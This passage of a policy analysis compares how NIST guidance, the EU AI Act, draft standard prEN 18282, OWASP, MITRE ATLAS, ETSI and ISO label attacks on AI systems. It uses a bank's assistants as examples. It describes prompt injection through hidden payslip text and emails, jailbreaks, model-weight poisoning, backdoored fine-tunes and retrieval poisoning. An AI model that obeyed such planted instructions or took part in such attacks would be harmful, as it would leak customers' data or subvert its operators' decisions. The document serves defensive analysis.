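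It doesn't lead to least privilege, the control that could keep the attacker from writing to the weights. NIST pairs least privilege with NISTAML.011, the identifier for model poisoning that makes a system unavailable or useless. An organisation that meets NIST's assumptions would already have least privilege in some form, but someone who searched by identifier would miss the specific advice for AI, such as giving each training pipeline its own account and limiting service accounts to particular model files. NIST could fix this by adding one identifier.

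NIST also pairs least privilege with an identifier that does fit, NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, but the control covers only some of the attackers. The employer in the first example retrains its system on the results of interviews and hires, so applicants can add to the training data by applying, without an account on the system. Restricting employees' access would not keep out a CV designed to mislead the next version. NIST also pairs NISTAML.013 with threat modelling, which could reveal this route but would not close it. Another control on NIST's list, restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, would be hard to apply to job applications from the public.

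**Denial of service.** Control SC-05(03) has organisations watch for uncontrolled queries and unusual activity that could make a system fail. NIST pairs it only with NISTAML.031, which covers attempts to extract a model's design or weights by querying it. The obvious match would be NISTAML.014, which covers inputs that make a model use far more time and energy than normal, but NIST lists that identifier beside none of the 11 controls. Software that looked up NISTAML.014 would therefore report that no control exists, even though SC-05(03) is suitable.

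The two identifiers for backdoors also don't appear beside any worked control. An organisation could adopt all 11 examples and never run a test designed to find a trigger. Some of the proposed additions, including integrity checks, provenance records and checks that components are authentic, would help with backdoors that someone adds after training, but they would not reveal one that the original developer unknowingly trained into the model.

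Some of the pairings are sound. NIST pairs a control against data leaks with the identifiers for attacks that extract models, reconstruct training data or work out whose records a model learned from. The control fits these attacks, and NIST explains that an attacker can use leaked details to prepare further attacks. The weaker pairings need the same kind of explanation, because a reader can't tell from an identifier alone how the control is supposed to stop the attack.

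### The Cyber AI Profile and the Generative AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), instead starts from the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and sets priorities for organisations that use AI or face attackers who do. Because the profile is organised by outcome, a wrong attack name should matter less than in the overlays. But organisations still have to choose controls to achieve each outcome, and Megas and colleagues refer them to the overlays for more detailed guidance on that choice.

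The profile has three parts: "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for cybersecurity, and "Thwart" covers attacks that criminals carry out with AI. The last could cause confusion, because people use "AI attack" both for an attack on an AI system and for an attack that uses one. A phishing email that a criminal wrote with a chatbot belongs under "Thwart". An email with hidden instructions for the bank's assistant belongs under "Secure", even if a person wrote it. One email can belong under both, and training staff to spot phishing would not protect an assistant that reads the inbox before any employee does.

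Megas and colleagues published this text in December 2025 as a preliminary draft. It has about 70 pages of tables on outcomes and a one-page glossary, and they asked readers which terms to add. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May 2026 but no later draft, and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

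The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the voluntary profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. The profile's short glossary could then matter in disputes that NIST did not have in mind. A company that trained its staff to recognise AI-written phishing might argue that it had dealt with "AI attacks", while a customer whose records leaked through an AI assistant would mean something else by the phrase.

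NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, published in July 2024, applies the agency's AI Risk Management Framework to generative systems. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it to help assess risks, including those from attacks. But it came out eight months before the 2025 taxonomy, so its suggested actions could not use the taxonomy's new identifiers. A bank that wants to connect the two documents has to match them by attack name. For "prompt injection", it should first check whether the text means an attack by the user, an attack by a third party or both.

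## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

NIST's definitions bind people only when a contract or rule adopts them, but the EU AI Act is law. Its main cybersecurity provision, Article 15(5), names several attacks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, to turn the provision into detailed requirements.

Article 15(5) applies only to "high-risk" systems. These are either regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components, or systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). Judging whether someone is creditworthy is a high-risk use. The bank's chat assistant, which explains fees and freezes cards, probably isn't high-risk, so an attacker could take it over without anyone breaching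 Article 15(5).

Suppose the bank also buys a loan assistant from a software company. The assistant runs on a rented general-purpose language model, chats with applicants, reads their payslips and scores each application.

### The new dates

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. One reason was that the supporting standards, which the European Commission had originally requested by 30 April 2025, were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

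The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new timetable. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the loan assistant, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that fall under existing product laws, such as those in medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software company starts selling its loan assistant in November 2027 and never substantially modifies it, the bank could use it for years without Article 15(5) applying.

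### The wording of Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) begins with a general duty for high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This duty also covers attacks that don't target the AI itself, such as using a stolen administrator password to change the loan assistant's scores.

The second sentence requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take this to mean that a provider doesn't have to stop every attack, since attackers keep adapting, but that the remaining risk must be acceptable.

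They contrast this with Article 15(4), which covers accidental errors and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". If the loan assistant obeys a stray sentence in an honest applicant's letter, as the demonstration chatbot obeyed the sample prompt about a gerbil, the stricter Article 15(4) applies. If a fraudster wrote the sentence, Article 15(5) applies, although the same repair might fix both problems.

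The third sentence contains the list that people are most likely to copy into a checklist. Solutions for weaknesses specific to AI must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- attacks on the training dataset, which the Act calls data poisoning;
- attacks on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning;
- inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion;
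- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The last item, "model flaws", is odd because a flaw is not an attack. Nolte and colleagues point out that the term has no established meaning in machine learning research. It could mean programming errors or any weakness that lets someone exploit the model, and they prefer the second reading.

Recital 76 gives the reasons for the rule. Recitals help people interpret an EU law but are not strictly binding. This one refers to "malicious" third parties, whereas Article 15(5) refers to unauthorised ones. It describes data poisoning as an attack on training data and adversarial attacks as attacks on trained models. It also mentions weaknesses in a system's "digital assets" and in the underlying computer infrastructure, which Article 15(5) does not list.

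There is a good case for reading the article broadly. The opening duty is general, and the list is not complete because it only covers what solutions must "include". "Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure that makes no sense for its system, but doesn't excuse it from dealing with an unlisted attack. On this reading, a loan assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a payslip is not resilient, whatever the attack is called.

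In practice, providers will often be the first to decide what the Act requires. For credit scoring, the Act lets them assess their own compliance without an outside body. A provider that only works through the list could miss attacks that the general duty covers.

### A jailbreak by a permitted user

An applicant with an account has permission to use the loan assistant. If the applicant jailbreaks it, a provider could argue that no unauthorised third party was involved and leave jailbreaking out of its security plan.

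Spain's AI supervisory agency reads the phrase more broadly. In its non-binding guide to the Act's cybersecurity requirements, AESIA (2025) explains that attacks can come from employees who act outside their role and from users, "legitimate or not", who turn a system to illegal purposes. One of its examples is a legitimate user who extracts other people's earlier queries. Nolte and colleagues likewise consider jailbreaking closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

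The broad reading is more convincing. Permission to apply for a loan isn't permission to change how the assistant behaves, and under the narrow reading an attacker could escape the rule by opening an account. But AESIA's view doesn't bind any court, and calling a provider's own employee a "third party" goes well beyond the term's ordinary meaning.

Even on the broad reading, the provider would not have to treat every jailbreak alike. An applicant who gets the assistant to write a rude poem has altered its output, but the risk is small. Much stronger protection would be appropriate against jailbreaks that reveal another applicant's salary.

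A fraudster with no account is clearly an unauthorised third party, so the opening duty covers indirect prompt injection more plainly than it covers jailbreaking, though the list names neither attack.

### An edit to the finished model

The phrase "pre-trained components used in training" covers a base model that a company trains further. Suppose someone edits the weights of an open model and republishes it, as Huynh and Hardouin did with PoisonGPT. If the software company downloads the edited model and fine-tunes it to score loans, the model is a pre-trained component used in training, so the edit is model poisoning under the Act. If the company uses the model without further training, the phrase doesn't cover the edit. It also doesn't cover an edit that an intruder makes on the bank's server after the company has delivered the system.

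The law's general duty already covers an intruder who changes the loan assistant's scores, and a weights file is surely one of the "digital assets" in Recital 76. But the definition in the list is too narrow. A provider could verify its training data and its base model, mark both items as done, and never give the bank a way to check the file it loads.

Nolte and colleagues suggest testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. Prompt injection is specific to AI by this test, because a fixed set of rules would not carry out an instruction written in a payslip. An unguarded weights file is not, because an intruder could edit a file of rules just as easily. It is reasonable to class the break-in as an ordinary security problem, but the test does not account for one difference,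 which is that a changed weight, unlike a changed rule, cannot be read.

AESIA's guide defines model poisoning more broadly, to include changing a model's parameters directly, but it has no set of controls under that name. Its sections deal with data manipulation, adversarial attacks and system flaws. Advice on keeping versions of the model appears under "model theft", and advice on preventing changes in transit is under access to the model's code. These measures could help, but someone looking up model poisoning would not find them easily.

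A more serious problem with the guide is that none of the tests it recommends for backdoors is designed to find a secret trigger in the model's weights. AESIA lists backdoors as model flaws and recommends scanning the code, testing the running software, and attacking the model with evasion, inversion (trying to recover training data) and extraction (trying to copy the model).

Elsewhere the guide recommends STRIP, a technique for finding triggers. STRIP disturbs the inputs and checks how much the results vary, since a trigger can keep a model's answer fixed when it should change. But researchers developed STRIP for image systems, and AESIA lists it under data poisoning. A provider who looked up "backdoor" would find the code scans and miss the more relevant test.

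### Instructions hidden in a payslip

An applicant might add white text to a payslip, telling any AI that reads it to give the application the highest score. The payslip fits the Act's description of an adversarial example quite well, because it is an input designed to make the model give a wrong answer.

The description less clearly covers a document containing an instruction for the loan assistant to email another applicant's file to a stranger. The model interprets the instruction correctly, and its mistake is to follow it when the person who wrote it had no authority. This still seems to be a mistake in the ordinary sense. But a provider that tests only for adversarial examples in the usual technical sense, such as slightly altered inputs that change a classification, would not test for this attack.

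Prompt injection could also exploit a "model flaw" if that means any weakness in the design, such as a language model's lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The term doesn't fit if "flaw" means a programming error, because the model is working as its developer built it.

Prompt injection can therefore count as both an adversarial example and a model flaw, or as neither. The general duty applies in every case, but the label affects which controls a provider finds. AESIA does not name prompt injection or jailbreaking, although it refers readers to OWASP's list of risks for language models. Its recommended defences against hostile inputs are cleaning the data, flagging values outside the expected range and training on adversarial examples.

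Those controls make sense for one of the guide's own examples, a system that decides applications for public aid from structured fields. They are much weaker against a payslip with normal figures and a hidden sentence. The guide recommends least privilege for people who work on or use the system, but not for tools a model can call. The software company would do better to have ordinary software extract the salary and pass only that number to the scoring model.

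### The draft standard

A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. If prEN 18282 becomes harmonised, its definitions will therefore matter more than those in a voluntary guide. CEN submitted the draft to its national members for enquiry, a formal consultation, on 7 May 2026. iTeh's standards catalogue lists no later stage, marks the draft as not harmonised and gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. If CEN keeps to that date, companies will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before the December 2027 deadline.

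The publishers sell the full draft. The free sample contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and the definitions as far as the letter O. The definitions are broader than the Act's list in several places, and they overlap:

| Term in the draft | What the definition covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, "including" data used in inference or retrieval | Could include almost any hostile input |
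| Model poisoning | Manipulated parameters, architectures, training processes or pre-trained components | Broader than the draft's own scope clause |
| Model evasion | Altering correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of input | Also fits backdoors and some weight edits |
| Adversarial example | An input with a small change that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | Leaves out a message that is hostile throughout |
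| Direct prompt injection | Crafted instructions given directly to the system, against its intended use | Also fits many jailbreaks |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions placed in data that the system later processes | The user may have placed them there |
| Model flaw | A weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation | Fits the weaknesses behind many other attacks |

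The definition of data poisoning, adapted from a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, is hard to follow because it begins with data used to train the model and then "includes" data not used for training, such as retrieved documents. Including these documents is defensible if the controls cover them.

But the draft also defines "inference data" as data a model receives while operating, including user inputs and system prompts. If "data used during inference" means the same thing, data poisoning covers an applicant's jailbreak, the hostile payslip and the secret change to Grok's instructions. A supplier could then test for only one of these and truthfully report that it had tested for data poisoning. Separate entries for training data and data read at run time would prevent this.

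The draft's definition of model poisoning is better than the Act's because it includes changes to parameters at any time, so it covers both PoisonGPT and an edit on the bank's server. However, the draft's scope clause repeats the Act's narrower phrase about components used in training. The committee should make the definition and the scope clause consistent, or providers will be able to choose whichever suits them.

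Model evasion usually means altering an input to fool an unmodified model. The draft's definition requires only that the attacker can alter correct behaviour on certain inputs, even if the inputs are unaltered or the model has been modified. It therefore also covers backdoors, which change behaviour on inputs with a trigger, and rank-one edits, which change a model's answers about one subject. This looks like a drafting error, because replacing the model removes a backdoor but does not prevent evasion.

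The draft standard has no separate definition of "backdoor", though the word appears in a note to the definition of model poisoning. The same backdoor could therefore count as data poisoning, model poisoning or evasion, depending on how it was introduced and which definition the provider uses. A test for backdoor triggers would fit in clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", and it would be worth checking whether the final text requires one.

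Jailbreaking has no entry either, but the definition of direct prompt injection covers many jailbreaks and doesn't depend on whether the attacker had permission to use the system. The introduction also tells readers to consider foreseeable misuse. In the payslip case, the applicant is the user, but the instruction is inside a document. The draft's notes suggest calling this indirect injection. That label is sensible because it directs attention to the document, but a provider should not assume that indirect injection always comes from an outsider.

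In one respect the draft is more complete than NIST's 2025 taxonomy. It has an entry for deserialisation attacks, which NIST dropped.

The draft standard also uses "control" in an unusual way, to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. Its general word for a safeguard is "measure". If the bank asked its supplier for "controls against data poisoning under prEN 18282", the supplier could answer from the last of the five subclauses and say nothing about prevention or detection.

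### Five long clauses and a short one

Clause 10 follows the Act's list. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each get a clause with subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. These five clauses take up about eleven pages. Threats related to generative AI are grouped in clause 10.6, which is less than a page long, since the contents list of the German edition shows clauses 10.6 and 11 starting on the same page.

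Neither the length nor the heading of the clause "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)" shows whether it is adequate. A short clause could apply all the earlier clauses to language models and also require limits on an agent's tools, or it could do much less. The bank should check the final text for limits on what a model can do after it reads hostile text, and for a test of those limits. None of the headings in clause 11 mentions prompt injection, although "adversarial testing" and "red-team testing" could both include it.

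The draft's introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided it justifies them in its technical documentation. This is realistic for prompt injection, which has no complete fix. The introduction excludes conventional cybersecurity from the scope, and the committee expects companies to use other standards for it. Protecting a server that holds a weights file could count as either AI-specific or conventional cybersecurity, so the software company should make sure that one of its standards covers it.

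### Jailbreaking in the rules for large models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues could not tell whether this is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. They note that several other language versions of the Act use the same word for both.

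Recital 115 lists the threats behind this duty, including model theft, unauthorised releases and "circumvention of safety measures". Nolte and colleagues equate the last of these with jailbreaking. For this duty, it doesn't matter whether the user counts as an unauthorised third party.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It classes resistance to jailbreaking as a safety mitigation and protection of the model's weights as a security mitigation, while the recital puts both under cybersecurity. The difference should do little harm, because the same company has to implement both, but a buyer who asked only for its security measures might receive nothing about jailbreaks.

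Article 55 does not cover everything built on these models. The developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and give less weight to instructions in documents, but the software company decides what the loan assistant can do with applicants' files. If the company uses a small open model without systemic risk, its developer has no cybersecurity duty under Article 55, and the software company must meet Article 15 alone.

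If the bank's ordinary chat assistant runs on such a model, neither article applies. This limit is deliberate, because lawmakers chose to regulate according to risk. But a statement that the assistant "complies with the EU AI Act" would then not show that anyone had tested it for prompt injection.

The Omnibus added a rule that deals with jailbreaking more directly. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible. According to Recital 12 of the Omnibus, safeguards should take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification".

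That describes a jailbreak without using the word. The recital also suggests controls such as refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and ways to detect abuse. It gives less guidance on fine-tuning an open model to remove its refusals, which may well count as a significant technical modification. The ban is defined by harmful output rather than by the name of an attack, so a provider can't avoid it by calling the attack something else. However, it covers only two kinds of material.

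### Who has to act

For the loan assistant, the software company is the system's provider, the bank is its deployer, and the company that developed the language model is the provider of the general-purpose model. The Article 15 duty falls on the software company. Nolte and colleagues explain that the bank must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, which must describe the cybersecurity measures in place.

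These responsibilities can shift between the provider and the bank. In AESIA's guide, a provider that runs the system as an online service applies all the cybersecurity measures. If the bank runs the system on its own servers, it must protect the model as one of its assets, following the provider's instructions. If the bank also does the final training, it takes on the provider's duties for the data. Under Article 25 of the Act, a bank that started using its ordinary chat assistant to score loans could become the provider of a high-risk system.

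Suppose the bank discovers that a payslip with hidden instructions has raised an applicant's score. The label in its incident report could determine who receives the complaint:

| Label | Who would probably act | Likely response | Would the payslip still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Whoever trained the model | Search the training data | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | The model provider | Strengthen refusals | Probably, since asking for a high score is not a forbidden request |
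| Evasion | The software company | Train on altered payslips and flag unusual ones | Less often |
| Indirect prompt injection | The software company, with the bank | Pass only checked figures to the scoring model | No, if the scoring model never sees the text |

The first label would be correct under the draft standard's broad definition, but using it could still lead to the complaint going to the wrong company. The bank can avoid this by recording both the name of the attack and where the hostile text entered the system.

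If an intruder edits the weights file on the bank's server, the software company could check its own copy, find nothing wrong and reply that nobody had poisoned its model. Only the bank can check the file in use, but it needs a signature or hash from the company. If the company's instructions don't mention that check, the bank could follow them fully and still run the altered model. The company has the duty to make the system resilient, so it should supply the signature or hash and require the check in its instructions.

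The positions are reversed when the bank's own collection of lending rules contains a false page. The software company can provide a way to approve documents, but the bank decides who may add them. The model provider can do little about either problem.

### What incident reports would capture

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities. This duty depends on the incident's consequences, whatever the attack is called. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

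This avoids arguments over labels but leaves out many attacks that would be useful to know about. If the software company found a backdoor before anyone had used it, it would probably have no serious incident to report. A payslip that got one applicant an undeserved loan might not qualify either. If hidden instructions made the assistant send out applicants' files, the breach of their data protection rights could make the leak reportable. The same leak from the bank's ordinary chat assistant would not be covered by this duty, because that system is not high-risk, though data protection law or financial rules might require a separate report.

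The draft standard defines a cybersecurity incident more broadly. It includes events that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it would cover the unused backdoor. A provider following the standard might therefore record the backdoor without having to report it to the authorities.

Serious incident reports will also go to different authorities. According to Orrick, the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and of systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office will receive the reports for these systems, while national authorities will generally receive the others. If two assistants followed the same hidden instruction, one report could go to the AI Office and the other to a national regulator. Unless both reports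 described how the instruction entered the system, regulators might not notice that the attack was the same.

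## How OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, ETSI and ISO file the same attack

Regulators can match two companies' reports of the same attack more easily if both companies use the same terms. Companies can take those terms from several published frameworks, but the frameworks group attacks differently.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, produces a ranked list called the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August for developers, architects, security teams and their managers. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, in the same style as MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for conventional systems. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* describes the OWASP lists as covering what can go wrong and ATLAS as covering how attackers cause it.

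The other two are formal standards. ETSI EN 304 223, from January 2026, sets baseline security requirements for organisations that build or run AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090, from October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems.

### Four test cases

Four attacks on the bank show how OWASP and ATLAS classify attacks differently. In the first, a customer jailbreaks the assistant. In the second, the bank downloads an open model from a public repository after someone has edited the model's weights, as Huynh and Hardouin did with GPT-J. In the third, a fraudster adds a help page with a false fraud hotline to the collection the assistant searches. In the fourth, a contractor slips examples with a secret trigger into the bank's fine-tuning data. The ATLAS column uses MITRE's technique names from 2025.

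| Attack | OWASP, 2025 edition | OWASP, 2026 edition | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by a customer | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM Jailbreak |
| Edited model on a public repository | LLM03 Supply Chain or LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 Supply Chain or LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Manipulate AI Model, Publish Poisoned Models and AI Supply Chain Compromise |
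| Help page with a false hotline | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning or LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning or LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and arguably LLM01 | RAG Poisoning |
| Backdoored fine-tune | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Poison Training Data and Manipulate AI Model |

*OWASP LLM01*, a copy of the 2025 entry, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. It also says the two need different defences: developers can reduce injection through system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security tests for AI agents, reports that the 2026 edition classes jailbreaking as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker aims to make the model break its safety rules.

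This grouping is defensible, but the shared code doesn't show a difference that matters to the bank, because LLM01 also covers indirect injection. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes an example from the new edition in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and the user's model acts on it with the user's access. The bank's inbox assistant is exposed to this attack. A supplier that had tested only jailbreaks could truthfully write "LLM01: tested". NIST at least gives injections by third parties their own identifier.

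**The edited model.** OWASP renamed its 2023 entry "Training Data Poisoning" to "Data and Model Poisoning" in the 2025 edition. But *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* opens by defining only data poisoning, as the manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text and lets software find texts with similar meanings.) A rank-one edit manipulates none of this data. OWASP evidently meant to include such edits, though, because the entry's references include PoisonGPT, as the Japanese translation *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)* shows.

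According to Respan, the 2026 poisoning entry extends to the distribution of models, while the supply chain entry now covers a published model that does not match its description. PoisonGPT fits both, but the two entries lead to different defences. For supply chain, Respan describes integrity checks, signatures and file hashes, which could expose the edit. For poisoning, Eric (2026), a developer who worked through the mitigations for all ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found mainly data governance, along with sandboxing and anomaly detection. A bank that filed the edit under poisoning could govern its own data very well and still load the altered model.

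**The false hotline.** Respan reports that in OWASP's 2026 edition, poisoning can happen wherever a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, so the planted page counts as poisoning. Eric notes that the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses also covers contaminated knowledge bases. OWASP separates that entry from prompt injection because it concerns how similarity search works, and many of the attacks, such as reconstructing a text from its embedding or showing one customer's documents to another, need no instruction in the retrieved text.

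The main defences Eric found under vector weaknesses are fine-grained access control and a database that checks who may see each document. These work well against the leak between customers, but every customer is supposed to see the bank's help pages, so a check on readers would let the false hotline through. The bank needs to control who can add pages and review what they write. AI Posture Check's *Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04)*, from a self-assessment website, files a poisoned collection under poisoning and recommends reviewing its content. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* instead puts a poisoned wiki page under prompt injection, a label that suits a page with a hidden instruction better than one with a wrong phone number.

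**The backdoored fine-tune.** OWASP's 2026 poisoning entry includes "fine-tuning subversion", the use of fine-tuning to install a trigger or remove a model's refusals. This improves on NIST's index, which has no identifier for removing refusals this way. It is less clear which OWASP entry applies if the bank downloads a finished fine-tune instead of making its own, because the supply chain entry covers downloaded models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour).

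AI Posture Check shows what can follow from that choice. It lists adversarial testing for backdoors under poisoning. But AI Posture Check's *Supply Chain (LLM03)* gives a downloaded model with a trigger phrase as its first example, then recommends five controls that don't include such a test:

- tracking where the model came from;
- checks on the vendor;
- fingerprinting the model on receipt;
- reproducible training where applicable;
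- continuous monitoring of the vendor.

If an honest developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the model could pass all of these checks, and repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor. The bank could then load the model without anyone having looked for a trigger. This fault is in one website's reading of the list, not in OWASP's guidance. A backdoor test might also have missed the trigger, but the bank would at least have known that the other checks did not cover backdoors.

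ATLAS deals better with attacks that have several steps, because an investigator can record a technique for each. PoisonGPT, for example, involved manipulating a model and publishing it, and anyone who then used it would have suffered a supply chain compromise. MITRE lists jailbreaking separately from prompt injection but notes that an attacker can use a prompt injection to achieve it. Indirect injection has its own identifier, AML.T0051.001. Labels may still be inconsistent, since security vendors often gave the same threat different but valid names from ATT&CK.

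### The two formal standards

ETSI EN 304 223 grew out of the British AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. It sets out duties under principles such as securing the supply chain and testing the system, whereas OWASP files attacks under codes. This reduces the standard's dependence on labels but doesn't remove it. The British code defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, which excludes the false help page because nobody trains a model on it.

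Under the same code, developers and operators should include attacks specific to AI in their threat modelling, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a certain record was in the training data). The list is not meant to be complete, and a bank that modelled only those three attacks would miss the fraudster's email. Under a separate provision, an AI system should have only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would limit the damage from the email whatever the attack is called. A bank that relies on the ETSI standard should check how the January 2026 text words these points.

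ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance rather than requirements, so auditors can't certify against it. Other standards can still reuse its definitions, as the draft European standard does for data poisoning. Anyone citing the published ISO text should check whether its definition also covers retrieved data and, if so, whether the recommended controls do too.

### The incidents behind OWASP's ranking

OWASP based its earlier rankings on a vote by practitioners. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs (2026) that the team built classifiers to read the records. The classifiers found 6,639 records detailed enough to sort. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

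The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. To see what this means, suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for its votes, v, and another for its incidents, d, and that its total is

0.75v + 0.25d

A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75, while one with a middling vote of 0.6 and the highest possible incident score would score 0.70. Incident data can move a risk up or down the list, but it can't easily remove one that practitioners agree on.

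Prompt injection came first in OWASP's top ten, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP must therefore have sorted the incidents into more than ten categories.

OWASP explains the low number as a "defence effect". Security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the number would also be low if the attack were rare, victims didn't notice it, or classifiers counted it under another heading. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further, taking the low count to mean that "the defenses are working". The incident data can't show this, and Nasr and colleagues got past most of the published defences they attacked directly.

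The choice of category could account for much of the gap. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks as ways into a system, amplifiers that make an attack worse, and final impacts. Prompt injection is a way in, and disclosure of sensitive information is an impact. The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. One attack can therefore fall into three categories. When a fraudster's email makes a bank's assistant forward customer records, the email is a prompt injection, the assistant's unnecessary access is excessive agency, and the result is disclosure. A hundred such emails would add 100 to the prompt injection count if the classifiers sorted by cause, and nothing if they sorted by harm.

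The definition is also broad. Respan describes prompt injection in the 2026 edition as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Read literally, that covers a jailbreak, a slightly altered image that fools a classifier and even the phrase that activates a backdoor. People who applied it literally would probably have found a great many cases. Prompt injection's low rank suggests that the people who classified the cases used a narrower definition or counted the consequences instead.

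Some incidents are hard to classify, including one of the eight in a separate OWASP review of early 2026. According to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026*, attackers used Claude to automate much of a breach of Mexican government agencies, which exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP labelled the incident excessive agency, disclosure of sensitive information and, from its list for AI agents, tool misuse. But Claude was the attackers' tool, and nothing in this account suggests that the agencies' own AI failed. If the attackers had to get around Claude's refusals, the incident would also count as prompt injection under OWASP's definitions.

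Misinformation moved the other way. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. The sources may explain part of the gap, since a database of AI harms is likely to contain many false answers that no attacker caused. The category is of limited use for choosing a defence anyway, because it describes a harm without identifying its cause.

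### A list for awareness used as a list of controls

OWASP's best defence against these complaints is that the Top 10 exists to raise awareness. Overlapping entries can even help, because a developer who reads about poisoned documents in two or three places has more chances to think about them. OWASP publishes requirements separately. Its Application Security Verification Standard contains about 350 for ordinary software, and a companion project is developing them for AI.

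The defence works for someone who reads the whole list, but less well for someone who looks up one code to choose a control. There is evidence that companies offer the list for that second purpose. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says that neither the LLM list nor OWASP's separate list for AI agents is a compliance framework, but that security teams use them to define controls and document risks for auditors. Respan reports that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline whatever its legal status. Both companies are vendors with a commercial interest, and neither counted how many auditors do this.

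Their products and templates are more direct evidence. AWS's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, part of a sample project, has users give each relevant risk exactly one OWASP code and record overlaps in a second field. It pairs prompt injection, coded LLM01, with two typical mitigations: cleaning the prompt before the model reads it, and a list of approved destinations for outgoing data. The list is a good defence against the fraudster's email because it could stop records from leaving the bank. It does nothing about the customer who wants advice on laundering money, which is also coded LLM01, because that customer gets the answer through the bank's own app.

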